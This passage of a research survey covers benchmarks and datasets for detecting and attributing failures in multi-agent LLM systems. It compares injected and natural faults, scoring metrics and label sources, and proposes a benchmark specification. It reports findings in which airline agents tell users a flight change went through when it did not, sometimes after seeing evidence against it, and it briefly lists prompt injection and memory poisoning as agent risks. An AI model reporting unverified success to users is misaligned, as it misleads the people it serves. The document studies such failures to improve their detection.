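| *Who&When*, Magentic-One (58) | 3.5 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

Weighted by the number of runs, training raised accuracy by about 25 points on the group's own data and 27 on the human-labelled failures, so the skill carried over well. AgenTracer's advantage over Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It led by about eight points on its own data, but the two were practically equal on *Who&When*. AgenTracer may have learned some habits of the labelling procedure that human annotators don't share. (Its percentages on its own data also fit slightly fewer runs than the test set contains, so a few may be missing.)

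It is unclear how much the injected failures contributed to these results, because Zhang and colleagues mix injected and natural failures in training and testing and don't report separate scores. Chen and colleagues, who built TraceElephant, also could not reproduce AgenTracer's published results. The training data for AEGIS and AgenTracer include questions from GAIA, as does *Who&When*, so the models may have trained on some of the questions in *Who&When*, though not on the same runs.

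### The same mistake, planted or natural

Injected errors can be a poor substitute for a model's own mistakes even when they match them exactly. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained small models to notice errors in step-by-step solutions to multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudokus. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by a statement that it was wrong and then the correct step.

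Each test cut off a solution just after its first error and let the model continue. The error was either planted by the injector or made naturally by a sister model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors and 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. The smallest drop, from 100% to 78%, was for Qwen2.5 on multiplication.

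The injector could produce the right kinds of error. Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted errors for each place where a model had gone wrong in multiplication, and these included exact matches for at least 95% of the natural errors. They conclude that natural errors depend on context. An injector chooses a place at random, whereas a model goes wrong where it mistakes a wrong step for a correct one, and a closely related model is likely to make the same mistake there.

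These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were continuing a solution as if it were their own, so the drop may be smaller for a large model that reads another agent's trace. But the drop suggests that when an LLM judge is the same model as the agents it checks, planted errors could make it look much better than it would be at detecting the agents' own mistakes.

### A flight change that never happened

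Injection experiments also measure how often agents act on false information. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent that does so may not have seen any contrary evidence, so this behavior doesn't prove that the agent ignored evidence.

In the main example, a user asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The injector blocks the change, so the reservation still lists the old flight, but the tool reports success. In one run, the agent tells the user that the change went through and only then looks up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight and still tells the user that the change went through. The agent adopted the fault in both runs, but it disregarded evidence from the reservation only in the second.

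He and colleagues record the step $T_E$ at which evidence against the false claim becomes visible to the agent, and the step $T_S$ at which the agent first uses the claim. The evidence is in time if $T_E$ comes before $T_S$, and late if it comes after. In some runs the evidence never appears.

The benchmark includes a fault only if an agent could have found the evidence in time using its normal tools. Each of the five models tested ran only on tasks it had solved without a fault. The agents adopted the fault in 101 of the 141 runs with blocked changes.

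| Evidence that nothing had changed | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|
| Visible before the agent used the result | 17 |
| Visible only afterwards | 27 |
| Never visible | 57 |

Of the 44 agents that adopted the fault and saw the evidence at some point, only 17 saw it in time. The overall adoption rate is 72%, but according to the percentages for each model, it was 30% in runs where the evidence was visible in time. Those were about 40% of all runs.

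The models differed mainly in whether they checked the reservation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw that it was unchanged and adopted the fault in all 30 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Luna saw this in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. At least 13 of the 17 runs in which an agent saw the evidence in time but disregarded it must have come from the smaller DeepSeek Flash.

Whether agents checked also depended on the interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation again, no agent saw the evidence in time, and adoption rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. Changing a line of text could therefore produce very different adoption rates for the same fault and model.

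Agents can also overlook evidence they have already received. In another test, the injector changed the date of a return flight to one before the outbound date. Both dates were in the same tool response, and the agents used the false return date in all 149 runs.

An LLM judge had trouble distinguishing the fault from the agent's reaction to it, even when given an explanation of the fault and of what would contradict it. The judge gave a verdict on 20 runs in which the agent had not adopted the fault, and wrongly classified 16 of them as adoption. It also classified 5 of 32 runs without a fault as adoption.

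All of these are single tool-using agents serving airline and shop customers. In a team, one agent may see that the reservation is unchanged while another talks to the user, so researchers would have to record what each agent had seen. Wang and colleagues report that most of their failed multi-agent runs already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure. The repair depends on whether an agent ignored that evidence or never received it. A team that never looks needs a mandatory check, while one that looks and carries on needs something that can block the action.

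### What software testers learned from artificial bugs

Software engineers have used artificial bugs to judge their tests since the 1970s. In mutation testing, a tool makes a small change to a program, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to", and runs the program's tests. If any test fails, the tests have caught the altered program, called a *mutant*. The share of mutants caught is a measure of the tests' quality.

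*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) explains that mutation testing rests on two assumptions. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so their mistakes resemble the small changes that mutation introduces. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests which catch simple bugs also catch most complex ones. Some mutated programs always produce the same output as the original, so no test can catch them. An injected fault that never takes effect causes the same problem in an agent benchmark.

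Whether mutants can replace real bugs seems to depend on what researchers use them for. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews earlier comparisons. In the first, Daran and Thévenod-Fosse found that mutants and real bugs produced similar errors and failures. Later work found that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well tests detect real bugs. But Patterson and colleagues concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for ordering tests to find bugs early. One possible reason is that tools spread mutants evenly through a program, while real bugs cluster. Standard mutations may also include too many simple arithmetic and logical bugs and too few flaws in algorithms or data structures, according to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026).

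The case for fault injection is weaker for agents than for ordinary software. A mutant and a real bug are both differences in source code, and a test normally gives the same result each time it runs. A planted message and a hallucination may contain the same words, but the hallucination comes from a model that gave those words a high probability, and the experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that this affects who notices the error. Agents also have no counterpart to the competent programmer, because their mistakes can be plans that were wrong from the start as well as small slips. Finally, agents may repair a fault in one run and act on it in the next.

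Testers can also check mutants against real bugs, because a bug fix records what was wrong. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) uses such fixes to test agents that diagnose data pipelines. Besides injecting faults, the researchers search public code for fixes and keep those where the symptom appears before the fix and disappears after it. They therefore know the cause of a natural fault without asking an annotator. This method could work for a retry loop without a limit, but not for an agent that hallucinates a hotel breakfast, because no code fix records that error. Even faults in code can be hard to reproduce. Morovati and colleagues, cited in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), could reproduce only 52% of the real deep-learning faults in curated collections.

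### What an injection test can support

An injection test can show how sensitive a detector is to a particular fault in a particular system, provided that researchers also test the detector on clean runs. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why the clean runs matter. Its judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, received only a customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of injected fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs and flagged the clean versions just as often.

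Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of clean runs that the judge flags from the share of matching faulty runs that it flags. The difference was zero for these four faults. It was 1.00 when the judge could read every step and was told to check each one, because the judge then flagged every faulty run and no clean ones. A developer can use the same comparison to choose between two detectors for a known fault, or to check whether a change to the team has made lost messages harder to detect.

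The test does not show how many failures the detector will catch in use. If failures of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of all failures, and the detector catches a share $r_k$ of them, its overall recall is

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k.$$

Suppose a detector for the Lisbon team catches 90% of tool errors and 10% of misread prices. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its recall is 50%. If nine in ten of the team's real failures are misread prices, its recall falls to 18%, and if nine in ten are tool errors, it rises to 82%. An injection test can estimate $r_k$ only for natural faults that resemble the injected ones. It cannot estimate $w_k$, because the researchers chose the mix themselves. To estimate $w_k$, somebody has to read a sample of the team's own failed runs.

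## What do public datasets make comparable, and what would a standard benchmark need?

A developer who wants a detector for the Lisbon team can't use the following three published scores to rank the options, because each score measures a different task. Solomon and colleagues' combined autoencoder has an F1 of 0.733 on hallucinations, but it only classifies a run as normal or not. DeepSeek-v4-pro identifies the right fault in 24.8% of AgentChaosBench's faulty traces, choosing among eleven conditions. Gemini-2.5-Pro finds the responsible step in 41.1% of AgentHallu's hallucinated runs, where it has to pick one step from an average of 7.6.

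Even scores with the same name can measure different things. For AgentHallu's verdicts, Liu and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated runs and the F1 for normal ones. Solomon and colleagues use the F1 for failures alone. A program that flags every run in AgentHallu scores 0.78 by the F1 for hallucinated runs alone and 0.39 by macro-F1. GPT-5 has a macro-F1 of 0.702, so a reader who compared that with 0.78 would wrongly conclude that GPT-5 did worse than a program that flags everything.

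### What do researchers have to share?

Testing detectors on the same public cases removes differences in difficulty. Otherwise, a detector may score lower than an older one only because its test was harder. Liu and colleagues tested three models on AgentHallu and on three older datasets of single answers, and the models' F1 was about 18% lower on AgentHallu.

Scores from different datasets are comparable only if the traces contain the same information and the labels follow the same rule. *Who&When* and TraceElephant both include runs of CaptainAgent and Magentic-One on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. When GPT-4o was given the whole log at once, along with the correct answer to the question, it found the responsible step in 5.3% of Magentic-One's runs in *Who&When*. Chen and colleagues report 25.2% for the same method in TraceElephant. TraceElephant's traces include the agents' inputs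 and a description of the system, and removing these lowered the method's accuracy over the whole benchmark from 28% to 16%. The fuller traces therefore explain part of the difference. The rest could come from differences in the runs or in the rule for assigning blame, since TraceElephant's labels can blame a verifier for missing another agent's error.

A shared split into training and test data has to cover several datasets. GAIA questions appear in *Who&When*, TraceElephant, MP-Bench and AgentHallu, and also in the data used to train the AEGIS and AgenTracer models. Splitting the GAIA questions themselves would keep detectors from being tested on questions they saw in training, but only if every research group used the same split.

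The choice of metric can change how models rank even when their answers stay the same. In and colleagues scored six models on Magentic-One's runs in MP-Bench using several metrics. One metric counts only the top five steps and gives extra weight to those that most experts marked. It ranked o3-mini second and GPT-5.1 fifth. The two models swapped places under another metric, which counts every ranked step and weights each in proportion to the number of experts who marked it.

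Smaller differences in scoring can also change a result, and a shared scoring script would remove them. Zhang and colleagues, who built AgentChaosBench, count an answer without a usable ranking as wrong, while AgentForesight's score on *Who&When* probably leaves out runs without an alarm. A shared script would treat both cases the same way. It could also report scores for simple baselines, such as flagging every run, blaming every agent, or searching the trace for error messages.

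### What the public datasets contain

| Dataset | Runs | Origin of the failures | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST-Data | 1,642, failed and successful | Natural | People for 210 runs, o1 for the rest |
| *Who&When* | 184 failed | Natural | Three experts, who agreed on one answer |
| TRAIL | 148, with 841 errors | Natural, some provoked by awkward instructions | Human annotators |
| AgentHallu | 443 hallucinated, 250 normal | Natural | Ten annotators, with suggestions from LLMs |
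| TraceElephant | 220 failed | Natural | Three experts, who agreed on one answer |
| MP-Bench | 289 failed | Natural | Three experts, with every answer kept |
| AgenTracer's data | 2,476 failed | Natural and injected | Reruns with corrected or corrupted steps |
| AEGIS | 9,533 failed | Injected | The injection program |
| AgentChaosBench | 250 faulty, 25 clean | Injected | The injection program |
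| MAS-FIRE | 815 tasks, with up to 15 faults each | Injected | The injection program, and GPT-5 for the agents' reactions |

*Who&When*, TraceElephant and MP-Bench, the three datasets in which experts looked for the step responsible for each failure, together have fewer than 700 failed runs. AEGIS has almost 14 times as many, but its labels record errors that a program inserted. In and colleagues chose accuracy over size, and their experts spent about 31 minutes on each Magentic-One run and 14 on each CaptainAgent run.

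Few of these datasets can be used to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs for TraceElephant but included only the 220 that failed in the benchmark. The 160 successful runs came from the same systems and task sources, so they would have made a good test of false alarms.

MAST-Data contains successful runs, but it isn't ready-made for that test either. Its Hugging Face dataset card, *MAD: Multi-Agent System Traces Dataset*, lists no field for whether the task succeeded. Each record holds the names of the system and its model, the benchmark task, the full trace, and a yes or no for each of the 14 failure modes. One ChatDev trace has nine of the first twelve modes, and the next trace in the file has none. Treating every trace with a failure mode as a failed run would be wrong, because successful agents also repeat steps.

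According to its README, *MAD* is under the CC BY 4.0 licence, so anyone may copy and adapt the data, even commercially, if they give credit. It may be hard to tell which version a researcher has, because the README describes records that link to each trace, while the dataset card describes records that contain the trace. The repository names also differ. The download code on the project's page, *MAST*, uses "MAD", but the README is in a repository called "MAST-Data".

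The MP-Bench paper (In et al.) links to a repository with the benchmark's code and data, and Chen et al. link to one for TraceElephant. Jia et al. have put the experimental data from MAS-FIRE online. Only a sample of AgentChaosBench was public when its paper appeared.

A public dataset may lack the information a given detector needs. Liu and colleagues reduce each step in AgentHallu to a thought, an action and an observation. The autoencoder that works from measurements needs durations and token counts, so it couldn't run on those steps as they stand, and nobody could repeat all three of the developer's scores on AgentHallu. OpenTelemetry's draft conventions for agent traces would help because they give tool calls, durations and token counts the same names in every system, but they don't define labels for failures.

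### One false claim, four sets of names

Suppose the Lisbon team's researcher again reports a hotel breakfast that isn't listed on the hotel's page, and the planner repeats the claim. Four classifications treat this event differently.

| Classification | The researcher invents the breakfast | The planner repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | No mode of its own | No or incomplete verification, if the planner should have checked |
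| MAS-FIRE | Hallucination | Blind trust, if the planner's prompt told it to trust the researcher |
| AgentHallu | Retrieval hallucination, because the message misrepresents the page | No separate label |
| LumiMAS | Hallucination, with the researcher as the root cause | No separate label |

MAS-FIRE names a fault by what the injector changed. Jia and colleagues list "Fully accepts and executes misinformation" as one reaction to an injected hallucination and "Fully accepts incorrect information from other agents" as one reaction to blind trust. The planner could behave identically in both cases, and only its prompt would show which fault the researchers had injected.

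When AgentHallu's annotators find a step that passes on an earlier error, they trace the error back and assign the hallucination to its source. If the user had wrongly told the team that breakfast was included, the category would change to human interaction, even though the planner would have written the same sentence.

LumiMAS gives the whole run one label and then looks for the first agent that behaved abnormally. The label also depends on where the false text came from. If an attacker had put that text into a database that the agents consult, the label would be memory poisoning.

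Solomon and colleagues tried to map their own failure types to MAST's modes. They match hallucination with loss of conversation history, conversation reset, task derailment, and a mismatch between reasoning and action. They leave out the verification modes, which they say their work focuses on little. Yet when an assistant invented the price of 20 fish, the MAST researchers labelled the failure "no or incomplete verification". Two groups using the same 14 modes could therefore label the same fabrication differently, and a detector trained on one group's labels would score lower on the other's.

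Lists written for security teams add more names for failures. Solomon and colleagues cite one from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its rankings of software security risks, that includes prompt injection, memory poisoning and "cascading hallucinations". In December 2025, OWASP published a separate top ten for agentic applications. Its entries include hijacked goals, poisoned memory and context, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, had published a taxonomy of failures in agentic systems in April 2025. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents, such as one agent impersonating another, from older ones, such as hallucination and amplified bias.

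These lists help a developer think of risks before a system goes into use. They work less well as labels because their categories overlap. A poisoned database entry that misleads the researcher agent, then the planner and then the writer is both memory poisoning and a cascading failure, so a dataset with one label per run would have to omit one.

It might be more useful to record what happened and derive the labels afterwards. In the breakfast example, annotators would note which agent first made the claim, whether anything that agent had read supported it, which agents repeated it, whether any of them had a duty to check it, and whether it reached the user. A program could produce most of the labels in the table from these five facts. It would also need the agents' prompts to distinguish blind trust from an ordinary failure to check.

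### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. A solution is accepted if the repaired program passes a fixed set of tests. OpenAI released it in 2024, after software developers screened an older collection for unfair tasks, and it became a standard measure of programming ability.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said that the benchmark had lost its value for this purpose (Epoch AI, 2026). The auditors examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. Epoch AI has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September.

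At least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. The auditors chose tasks that models found difficult, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the rest. Flaws on this scale do little damage while the best models solve a third of the tasks, because the difference between a good model and a bad one is much larger. They matter a great deal once a model solves nearly every fair task, because it can then improve its score only by guessing what a faulty test expects or by remembering the answer.

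Most tests of failure attribution are still far from that point, because a method that finds 30% of the responsible steps has many real mistakes to fix before wrong labels become its main problem. But flaws in the SWE-bench tasks went undetected for a long time even after a human check, so expert agreement on the labels in a smaller dataset doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

### Objections to a shared benchmark

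Public datasets go out of date. MAST-Data comes mostly from models of GPT-4o's generation, AgentHallu from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and AEGIS from GPT-4o mini. MAS-FIRE used GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, which are newer but no longer current. Researchers can still use old traces to rank detectors on old failures, but those traces are poor evidence of how the detectors would do on a newly built team of agents, which may make different mistakes or describe them more convincingly. Liu and colleagues accept this and say their dataset should keep growing as agents change.

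The names for failures may stay useful longer than the traces. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), for instance, could apply MAST's modes to new runs from ITBench. But a taxonomy can also become outdated. Annotators who must choose among 14 modes will put a new kind of failure into the nearest one, and the dataset will then appear to contain nothing new. As a partial remedy, In and colleagues ask every annotator to write down why a step was wrong and what the agent should have done. Someone who later defines a fifteenth mode could search these notes for examples. That works best if the benchmark keeps the original notes as well as the summaries a language model wrote from them.

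Public labels also get into training data. In MAST-Data, the trace and its labels are in the same record, so training on the file exposes a model to both. AgentChaosBench keeps its labels in a separate file and describes them as held out, but this means only that the detector doesn't see them during a test. Zhang and colleagues plan to release the benchmark with its scoring scripts, which compare each answer with that file. An organiser could instead keep the labels private and score submissions on request, but this costs money, and researchers can't study their detectors' mistakes without seeing the correct answers. The traces also remain exposed, because if a detector is a commercial model accessed over the internet, its vendor receives every test trace and could label the traces itself.

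Label errors are a worse problem when they favour one of the detectors. For AgentHallu, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro each drafted a solution to every question, and language models used these drafts to suggest the responsible step, which annotators then checked. Gemini-2.5-Pro later ranked first at finding the responsible step. It may well have been the best model, but some annotators may also have accepted plausible suggestions that they would not have made themselves. New annotators could label a sample without seeing any suggestions to test whether Gemini keeps its lead.

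The hardest objection to answer is that the most relevant traces are private. A company's records contain customers' messages, its own prompts and sometimes passwords. Removing all the text would protect this information. A detector could still look for loops, delays and unusual token counts, but it could not look for information that an agent had made up.

Companies could share less sensitive data on how often each kind of failure occurs, which injection tests can't measure. A company could label a few hundred of its own failed runs using a public definition and publish only the total for each kind. Others could then weight a detector's benchmark results by how common each kind of failure is. A company might publish flattering totals, so ideally an outside auditor would check the sample.

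### A specification

For a standard benchmark, the number of normal runs is the easiest requirement to calculate. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal runs. To measure that rate to within half a percentage point, with the usual 95% confidence, a test needs about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.005^2} \approx 1{,}500$$

normal runs. AgentChaosBench has 25 and AgentHallu has 250. By a similar calculation, measuring recall to within five points takes up to about 400 failures of each kind.

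A benchmark can contain a higher share of failures than real use does. If one run in a hundred fails in real use, matching that rate would take 40,000 runs to get 400 failures. The organiser can instead collect 400 failures and 1,500 normal runs, measure recall and the false positive rate separately, and use them to calculate precision at failure rates of 1%, 5% and 20%. The normal runs should come from the same systems and the same kinds of task as the failures, and someone has to check a sample of them for unnoticed errors.

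Three experts spent a total of 346 hours on MP-Bench's 289 runs. At that pace, labelling 400 natural failures would take about 480 hours. Labelling 400 of each of four kinds (hallucination, bias, exhaustion and textual manipulation) would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Many of the exhausted runs could be labelled using measurements, which would reduce that figure. Finding 400 natural failures of a rare kind might take longer than labelling them.

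Beyond the numbers, the evidence in this section and the earlier ones points to these requirements:

1. The benchmark keeps natural and injected failures in separate parts and reports a score for each. A single average would hide a detector that had learned the injector's habits.
2. Each trace contains the agents' inputs and outputs, tool results, durations, token counts and prompts.
3. At least three people label each natural failure without seeing a model's suggestions. The files keep every person's answer and explanation. One score can then use the steps on which they all agree, and another can use the full range of their answers.
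4. Developers receive a public set of labelled runs for building their detectors. The labels for the test set stay private, and no question appears in both.
5. Every release has a version number and a list of corrected labels, and every published score gives the version. The organiser rescores old submissions after a correction, which is possible only if researchers submit their answers and not just their totals.
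6. The same script scores every detector, counts missing answers as wrong, and prints the results of the simple baselines beside the detector's own.
7. The organiser runs the same tasks on new models at regular intervals and reports the results by model and date.

The injected part of a benchmark takes much less work to rerun than the natural part. When a new model appears, the organiser can repeat every run, and the injector writes the new labels while a program checks that each fault took effect. AgentChaosBench could be rerun this way today by replacing Qwen3.5-9B. People must label natural failures again each time, because a new model fails on different tasks and at different steps. TraceElephant's environments allow its runs to be repeated, but the old labels would not apply to a new model's runs. An organiser might realistically rerun the injected part for every major model and the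 natural part once a year, with new hidden test cases each time.

None of the datasets in the table meets all seven requirements. The easiest improvement would be for Chen and colleagues to add their 160 successful runs to TraceElephant, which now measures only attribution. Anyone could then measure false alarms on the same systems.
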